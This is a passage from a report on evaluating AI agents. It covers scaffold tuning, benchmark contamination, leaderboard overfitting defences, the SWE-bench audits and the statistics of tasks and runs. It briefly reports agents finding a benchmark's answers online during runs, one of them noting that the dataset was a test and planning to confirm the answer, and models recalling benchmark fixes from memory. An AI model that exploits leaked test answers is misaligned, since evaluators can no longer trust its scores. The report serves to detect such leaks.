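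GEPA improved the agent on the tuning tasks but seems to have made it worse on the new ones. The prompt it wrote helps explain why, since it had grown from 5 lines to 103 by adding lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness gained only one run on the tuning tasks but did best on the new ones. It made a general repair to the scaffold, which became better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed requests from the model.

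However, GEPA's agent passed only three fewer runs than the untuned one, which could easily be luck. The researchers work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and they emphasise a "lifelong average" in which their product leads with 76.4%. That average combines three rounds of testing, and the ten tasks count as new in only one of them, so performance on unseen tasks makes up about 15% of it. On the new tasks alone, RELAI-VCL passed one fewer run than Meta Harness.

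Some agents tune themselves as they work by writing down lessons from each task. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems with ten models. They gave each agent a series of tasks it had already failed three times and let it learn only from its failures, without telling it what had gone wrong. At intervals, they froze the agent's notes and tested it on a fixed set of unseen tasks.

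The lessons helped agents solve some of the tasks they came from. Some of these successes would have happened without the lessons, since an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time and may then succeed by luck. On the unseen tasks, agents improved little, and some got worse. A run of 800 household tasks in ALFWorld gave much the same result. The 2024 survey considered ALFWorld's unseen tasks, which are set in new rooms, too similar to the training tasks, so the lessons failed to carry over even to similar tasks.

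Many of the lessons were wrong. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". Even after Zhao and colleagues deleted every lesson they could not verify by hand, the agents in four of five set-ups did no better on unseen tasks than with no lessons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

Lessons from successful runs carried over better than lessons from failed ones. But the successes came from tasks the agent had solved three times out of three, while the failures came from tasks it had never solved. The difference may therefore arise because easy tasks yield more useful lessons than hard ones.

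The most positive result comes from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They began with a stripped-down version of AIDE, an agent that improves code by trial and error, and had another AI agent rewrite it 99 times in eight days. Each version had the same dollar budget for a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold design. The agent could see one set of scores as it worked, but the system used a second, hidden set to choose between versions, and accepted seven rewrites.

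The hidden scores were no longer a fair test once the system had used them to choose a winner. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the starting agent, a version from about halfway through the process and the final version on four outside benchmarks. Three covered machine learning and algorithm design and included none of the tasks used for selection. In the fourth, from a new domain, the agent had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Both rewritten versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the final one matched or beat an agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years.

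Of the four levels, this is good evidence for new tasks and suggestive evidence for new domains. The weather benchmark was a single task with three runs per agent. The halfway version did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites may have begun to fit the selection tasks, or the difference may be noise. At least one change was clearly specific to those tasks. The final agent patches a faulty scoring script that had been failing all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. The patch was a legitimate repair, but it would raise the selection score without making the agent better at research.

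Other changes were more general. The final agent works from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its typical prompt between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts on the same budget. The researchers could not determine which changes produced the gains, but there is an obvious reason why this one would help on almost any long task, as there is for Meta Harness's repair but not for GEPA's notes on individual tasks.

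### Does adaptation reveal ability or fit the test?

Adapting a scaffold to a benchmark can be legitimate. A model may fail because it lacks a tool it needs, and supplying the tool then reveals an ability the model already had. But the change may also contain information about the test. Both raise the score, so a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared scaffolds written for a single benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold, using the same models. Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. An apparent 13-point gap on TAU-bench came from ungraded runs. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but this result is less certain because the double counting that Liu later found affected some scaffolds more than others.

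These results show that specialised scaffolds score higher, but not why. SWE-agent's file-editing commands would probably help with bugs in other projects, while the CORE-Bench scaffold's prompts direct it towards that benchmark's tasks. To find out how much of each advantage is specific to the benchmark, someone would have to run both scaffolds on new tasks. No such test was needed for one scaffold in TAU-bench's official code, which included tasks from the benchmark among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this in the logs after paying for the runs, and excluded that scaffold from their results.

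A larger dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, has long taken care over held-out tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on unpublished task sets, to reduce overfitting.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the official setup. According to The Decoder, that setup threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and had the model compress older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without companies' own features keeps comparisons fair.

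By September, ARC Prize was running OpenAI's next model in two setups. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the scores and costs on unpublished games. Costs here are rounded to the nearest $100.

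| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

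In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, but only with the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores as a reason to doubt the higher one. ("Harness" here means the scaffold, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn anything a person can.) The article is right that the headline score measures the model and its software together, but so does every agent's score, including the 62.7%.

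The adapted setup seems mostly to reveal ability the model already has. Keeping earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations are general features that OpenAI offers for other work, and they contain nothing about the games, which were unpublished. The adapted setup also cost less at every level of effort, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with this setup even with reasoning turned off. This suggests that the main obstacle in the standard setup, which discards the model's reasoning after each move apart from a few notes, was losing track of earlier work.

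Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a similar jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95% with Strands' general-purpose scaffold. This is the vendor's own figure, and it would be much weaker evidence if it came from the public games, which anyone can play and tune for.

ARC Prize has a reasonable argument for keeping the standard setup. This setup gives the model all the information it needs and lets it decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to handle. The standard setup is also the only fair way to compare models from different companies under identical conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they are useful for different purposes. A researcher comparing models would want the standard score. A buyer who will use OpenAI's software anyway would want the adapted score. So would a forecaster of dangerous capabilities,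 since an attacker has no reason to leave useful features turned off.

Neither score can be used to tell whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, because both scores come from the same model and such training would raise them both. Testing for it would require a different kind of task. ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Under the rule for held-out tasks, a claim about general intelligence would require tests in unseen domains, because unseen games only support a claim about learning new games of this type.

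## Keeping held-out tasks unseen and detecting leaks

Held-out tasks are useful only while they stay unseen. Their answers can reach an agent through the model's training data, its developers' tuning, a search during the run, or the scores of many earlier submissions, and no single defence covers all four routes.

### Four routes for a leak

Benchmarks made from public material are the most exposed to contamination, because AI companies train their models on much of the public internet. SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, which also holds the human developers' fixes, so a model's training data can include a fix even if it excludes the benchmark. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), studied HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to the training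 data and those least similar. Some of that gap may arise because common problems are also easier.

Developers can also fit a model or scaffold to the test tasks. Researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained models on benchmark tasks and saw large gains on those tasks. The gains often did not appear on other benchmarks, or even on slightly different tasks in the same codebase.

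An agent with web access may come across the benchmark's answers during a run. In coding benchmarks, an agent can also find the answer offline if its copy of the project, taken from before the fix, includes the project's later history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes changing the official test environment of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro so that agents could not find the solutions in the change log.

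The fourth route needs no access to the tasks at all, because every score reveals a little about the answers behind it.

### How repeated scores give away a test

Suppose a contest has 100 yes/no questions with secret answers, and the organisers report the score of every entry. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random guesses. About 46 of them score above 50 by luck, and those average about 54. The entrant then makes a final sheet by taking the majority answer among those 46 sheets for each question. Each of the 46 is right slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final sheet scores about 72. The entrant would still score only about 50 on 100 new questions.

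Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack and prove that the error it causes can grow with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test questions. A developer who keeps every change that happened to raise the score has a similar effect, more slowly, without intending to cheat. A bug fix is harder to guess than a yes/no answer, but choosing the scaffold that scored highest out of many also inflates the score, as Gideoni and colleagues found with maths questions.

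Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows entrants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Few random answer sheets clear the margin, and each one that does raises the score the next must beat. With a suitable margin, the error grows no faster than (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(*k*/*n*) by 10 but this bound by only 1.26.

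In a version that needs no preset margin, the new entry has to win by more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the two entries. This margin is about seven points in the example, so the 99 sheets after the first would typically produce only one or two new numbers.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's because there had been little overfitting to prevent, so repeated submissions don't always ruin a test. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

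The Ladder is weaker against people who open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but it requires the amount of test data to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder can also hide real improvements on small benchmarks. If two agents get different results on a fifth of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the margin is nearly five points, and the leaderboard would hide any improvement smaller than that.

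Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a "reusable holdout" for developers who want to consult a held-out set many times. Their program, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer asks for some average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results are close, it returns the training result. The developer could already calculate that, so they learn only that the two agree.
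4. If the results are far apart, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so that developers can't work out the held-out result by probing it.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on noise. They made a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random features per example and a random label to predict, so no method can be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. But when an analyst used an ordinary held-out set both to help choose 500 features and to test the result, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the truth. In a second experiment, where 20 of the features carried information, an analyst using Thresholdout could still find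 a good predictor.

Agent benchmarks are too small for the mathematical guarantee. The paper's formula requires more than five million held-out examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the answers to 100 questions are within five points, even with the smallest budget. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks has to rely on cruder measures, such as limiting submissions and rounding scores. It can also save a second set of tasks for one final test, as Kaggle does when it ranks finished contests on data not used for the public leaderboard.

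### SWE-bench Verified, from release to retirement

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, partly to help track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the screened tasks, and chose 500 of the rest. It also warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks.

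On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

The auditors selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

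- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct fixes. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks and comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An otherwise perfect agent that failed all 82 would score about 84%, and the leading agents were already close to that. The audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the tasks that o3 solved, and Wang, Pradel and Liu had already found such tests on this benchmark.

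To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and official fix, and 15 turns to try different ways of getting each model to recall them. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5's questions had revealed too much. Staff then reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

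All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact task details for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID number.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it shows little about how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples and not a rate. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it in about version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, that added about six percentage points to its score.

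The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a competitive motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open models. But the published evidence also implicated OpenAI's own model, and outsiders can check the examples of faulty tests.

### SWE-bench Pro and its three sets

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

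Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets, with no codebase in more than one of them.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access | GPT-5's score in the revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results are public | 41.8% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks on overfitting | None |
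| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from start-ups | Tasks are private, results are public | 15.7% |

The open-source projects in SWE-bench Pro all have "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it still found some cases, though they were rarer and milder than before, and no model reproduced a whole fix from memory.

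In the revised paper, the best score was 43.6% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial one. That gap is not good evidence of leaks, because company code may simply be harder to work with, which is how Deng and colleagues interpret the result. The held-out set is better suited to detecting overfitting because it has the same kind of tasks as the public set. A much higher score on the public set than on the held-out set would suggest that a model had overfitted.

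In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in their working environments, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder gives an example in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test accepted only two.

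The best score on the public set had meanwhile risen from 23.3% at launch to 80.3% eight months later. An agent that failed every broken task could not have scored much above 70%. Some broken tasks were easier to pass because their tests were too lenient, but the engineers considered this the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the top agent passed all of those, it must also have passed some tasks with misleading instructions or unfair tests. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it, and the audit did not determine which.

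### What HAL's logs revealed

Training leaks happen before an evaluation starts, but agents can also find answers during a run, and their logs can show this. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues searched 2,184 logs from four benchmarks using Docent, a program that has a language model look for specified behaviour.

In eight documented cases, an agent working on AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, came across the benchmark's own answer online. Some agents found the answer in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and others found it in material about a research paper.

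Agents that find a benchmark's answer do not always use it. In two of the three cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent carried on without the answer. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for the place to eat nearest a park, among those open until 11 p.m. It found the answer "McDonald's", noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, and planned a search to confirm the answer. A leaderboard would overstate cheating if it counted every such discovery, and would miss it if it looked only at final answers.

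Eight should be treated as a minimum, because Docent may have missed cases. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of its findings by hand and found that between 87% and 100% were correct, but this kind of check measures false alarms, not missed cases. The samples also covered other behaviours, such as breaking instructions.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the logs to find the TAU-bench scaffold that put test tasks in the agent's prompt, but only after spending about $1,000 on the runs. Reading a few logs from a cheap trial run first might have saved most of that money.

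### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it mainly prevents or detects | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Training on the tasks, finding answers online | Outsiders cannot check for faults | Writing or licensing new material |
| Tasks dated after training | Training on the tasks | An agent with web access can find the published fix | Constant collection and checking |
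| Regular replacement | Tuning, repeated submissions | Old and new scores are not comparable | New tasks, and new runs of old agents |
| Marker strings | Training on the tasks, if developers filter them out | Copies and original sources may lack the marker | Almost nothing |
| Restricted network access | Finding answers online | The model may remember the answer, or the test environment may contain it | Engineering work, and no tasks that need the web |
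| Log review | Answers found during a run, test tasks in prompts | Leaks in training may leave no trace | Model calls and staff time |
| Fewer or coarser scores | Repeated submissions | People may use several accounts | Slower feedback for honest developers |

Private tasks are the strongest protection against training leaks, but they are expensive, so benchmarks tend to have few of them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on code licensed from companies. It has only ten tasks, though each of the eight agents tested attempted every task eight times. Testing a model through its provider's servers also sends the private tasks to the provider, so evaluators need an agreement that the provider won't keep or train on them. Deng and colleagues avoided using their commercial set for detailed analysis because of the risk of leaks.

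*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) names two benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, whose makers automated the collection of recent tasks because collecting them by hand is too slow. But automation could let through the same kinds of faulty test that human reviewers missed on SWE-bench Verified. A task also counts as recent only for models trained before its date, so two models may need different sets of tasks.

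Replacing the whole benchmark makes it hard to follow progress. The software company Cognition replaced version 1.1 of its coding benchmark in October 2026. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the old version, while SWE-2 falls from 50.0% to 23.9%. SWE-2 may have been overfitted to the old tasks. But the new tasks are also harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and SWE-2 may cope less well with harder tasks. Cognition would need new tasks of the old difficulty to separate the two explanations.

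A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can exclude any document containing it from the training data, and a model that can reproduce it has probably been trained on the files. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that benchmark makers password-protect published tasks. Neither measure would have fully protected SWE-bench, because its solutions are also in the original projects, which have no canary string.

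In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, agents have to rebuild a program that they can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised version of the benchmark, the intended set-up gives agents no access to the internet, the source code or the change history. This stops agents from looking up the answer, but a model may still remember some of the code, because the programs include well-known open-source software such as SQLite.

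A coding benchmark on a modest budget will probably get the best value from cutting off the network, deleting the project's later history, adding a marker string and reading a sample of logs. These steps cost little compared with writing tasks, but they leave the problem of training leaks largely unsolved. Anyone making an important decision should therefore also pay for at least a small private set.

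### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A serious drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for faults. Deng and colleagues had people verify every task in SWE-bench Pro, yet OpenAI found that about 30% of the public ones were broken. It could find this because it had the tasks, tests and reference solutions. The private held-out set probably has similar faults, since the same team built it in the same way.

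Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a rule for such cases. The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some of the tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should give a separate score for them.

Ganhotra presents evidence that AI companies know about the problem and publish the scores anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about signs of memorization to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in three of the SWE-bench benchmarks. Companies also advertise results on tests that nobody else can see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5%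 for the previous model, but did not disclose the tasks or how it had vetted them. Such a benchmark may be safe from public leaks, but readers have to trust that the company didn't tune its model on the test.

Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the totals from its two audits without saying which tasks were broken, so other researchers can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold that list, because the tasks were already public and in 2024 OpenAI had released its reviewers' verdicts on every task they screened.

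For private tasks, though, a complete audit trail could leak answers. If a test looks for a function name that the task description doesn't mention, publishing that requirement gives agents part of the answer. A sensible compromise would be to publish only totals while the tasks are in use, showing how many tasks the reviewers checked and how many they removed for each reason. Independent reviewers could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. When the makers replace the set, they could release the old tasks, tests and logs in full.

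Outside review of tasks deserves as much weight as keeping them secret. Faults in 30% of tasks could easily matter more than the few points that often separate leading agents, and secrecy does not fix them. Publishing a sample from the same source as the private set would let outsiders look for faults. It would also provide a test for leaks, since an agent that has seen only the public sample should do better on it than on the private set. The difference needed to count as evidence depends on the number of tasks and runs.

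## Deciding how many tasks and runs to pay for

A gap between an agent's public and private scores is evidence of a leak only if it is bigger than chance could easily produce. More tasks and more runs per task make scores more precise, but every run costs money and someone has to write each private task, so the budget limits both.

### What one evaluation costs

In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected prices from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs recent models in the OpenHands scaffold. The table shows how much it cost in June 2026 to run an agent once on every task.

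| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (writing code libraries) | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |
| GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests for bugs) | 500 | $810 | $460 | $735 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (visual software) | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |
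| All five | 1,736 | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 |

Prices on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) vary even more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that one pass through HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. For GAIA, the median was $140 and the maximum $2,829. Testing one agent on seven of HAL's benchmarks would cost about $790 at median prices.

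Princeton University's *HAL* site lists its most accurate agent on the small version of SWE-bench at $463.90, or $9.28 per task. HAL's figures are for models from 2025, and some are up to twice the true cost because of the double counting that Liu found. Even half of $9.28 is well above the $1.43 to $1.87 per task in the OpenHands figures for SWE-bench Verified.

Running each task several times multiplies the cost of an evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs per task would have raised the cost of HAL's original evaluation from $40,000 to about $320,000. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, a single pass costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading.

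### The standard error of a score

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the work it is meant to represent, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the one the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For an agent that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one run each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

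√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If an agent scores 70% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 61% to 79%. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of spreadsheet work, has only 70 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. It uses the same formula to calculate an upper limit on its standard error, which is 5.5 points at a score of 70%.

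The formula is too optimistic if tasks come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 before. Bugs from the same software project could have a similar effect, so a hundred tasks from three projects may give no more precision than a far smaller number of unrelated tasks.

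### New tasks or repeat runs

Some of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the sample, and some from the agent's inconsistency on each task. Let *B* be the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. With *K* runs on each of *n* tasks, the squared standard error is

(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*.

Adding tasks shrinks both parts, while adding repeats shrinks only *W*. For a fixed total of *N* runs, the expression becomes (*KB* + *W*)/*N*, which is smallest when *K* is 1. If suitable tasks are already available, the best use of the budget is therefore to run as many of them as possible, once each.

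*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured this split for a small coding agent, with eight runs on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Inconsistency between runs made up about a third of the variance. These figures imply that one run on each of the 128 tasks would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, and four runs on each would lower it only to 3.0. Spending the same money on one run on each of 512 different tasks would lower it to about 1.75.

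The best way to split a budget between tasks and repeated runs depends on the agent and the benchmark. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so repeats added very little. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, had mixed results on 16 of 32 test scenarios over five runs. A small pilot that runs each task a few times can show which case applies. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks.

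Repeats are also more useful when tasks are expensive to write. If writing a task costs *t* per agent tested and each run costs *r*, about √(*tW*/*rB*) runs per task gives the most precise result for the money. Suppose a private task costs $150 to write and will be used to test ten agents, and each run costs $1.50. Writing the task then costs $15 per agent, ten times the cost of a run. If *W* is half as large as *B*, as in the coding study, about two runs per task would be best.

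Repeated runs matter most when the goal is only to find out which of two agents does better on a particular list of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through SWE-bench Verified each agent would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, given typical variation between passes. Detecting a five-point difference takes two passes per agent, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36. At $760 a pass, testing for a one-point improvement would cost about $55,000 for the two agents and would not show whether the improvement holds on other tasks.

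Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty at no extra cost, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Detecting small differences still takes many tasks. In Miller's example, two models' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, but the calculation uses a variance of 1/9 where these assumptions give 1/12, so the correct number is 727. Both numbers assume no variation between runs. With a single pass-or-fail run per task, the benchmark needs about 3,600 tasks.

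### How large a public-private gap has to be

Suppose a benchmark has 300 public and 100 private tasks, drawn at random from the same source, and an agent's true success rate is 70% on both. With one run per task, the standard errors are

- public: √(0.7 × 0.3/300) = 2.6 points
- private: √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 4.6 points
- difference: √(2.6² + 4.6²) = 5.3 points.

Multiplying the standard error of 5.3 points by 1.96 gives 10.4, so the gap has to be about 10 points to be distinguishable from noise at the 95% level. If the agent scores 74% on the public tasks and 67% on the private ones, the evaluator can't conclude that anything leaked, but can't rule out a leak either. The test would detect a real gap of 10 points only about half the time, and the gap would have to be about 15 points for an 80% chance of detection.

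The threshold depends mostly on the size of the private set. Adding 100 private tasks would lower it from 10.4 points to 8.2, while adding 100 public tasks would lower it only to 10.0. If a third of the variance comes from inconsistency between runs, even unlimited repeats of all 400 tasks would lower the threshold only to about 8.5. A threshold of five points would take about 645 tasks in each set. SWE-bench Pro, with 731 public and 858 held-out tasks, is large enough by this calculation, but its tasks come from only 23 projects, so its true threshold is probably higher than calculated.

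### Running only the informative tasks

A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore proposes running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This follows item response theory, a statistical method for designing exams, in which a task with success rate *p* provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is 50%.

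Ndzomga tested the rule on Terminal-Bench and seven HAL benchmarks, choosing tasks without using the tested agent's results. The rule failed on SciCode, but on the other benchmarks it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The median saving per agent ranged from about $10 on TAU-bench to $189 on Online Mind2Web, assuming every task in a benchmark costs the same. Rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.95 with the full rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The saving is useful but modest. Hugging Face puts it at a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for older tests in which models only answer questions.

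The average correlation was still 0.93 for scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks. But the HAL benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so the best evidence about new kinds of agent comes from Terminal-Bench, which had 23. The rule kept 39 of the 89 tasks there, and 39 tasks picked at random did equally well on average. The 101 agents probably differed so much in ability that almost any large sample of tasks would have put them in roughly the right order. A high correlation across all 101 also doesn't guarantee the right order among the top few.

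The rule preserves scores less well than rankings. For new scaffolds, even the best selection methods explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% when the agent was new but its scaffold could be familiar. The rule also fails in some predictable situations:

- On SciCode, only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range, and the correlation fell to 0.74.
- A much stronger agent may solve nearly all the middle tasks. The tasks that could show how much better it is are the hard ones that the rule removed, so Ndzomga recommends a full run after a big jump in ability.
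- A new benchmark has no earlier results. About five to ten agents have to complete the full set first, and closer to 15 for stable choices.

An evaluator who uses any new private set to look for leaks needs scores that can be compared with those on the public set. Scores on a filtered private set would not be comparable with scores on the full public set.

### Stopping runs early

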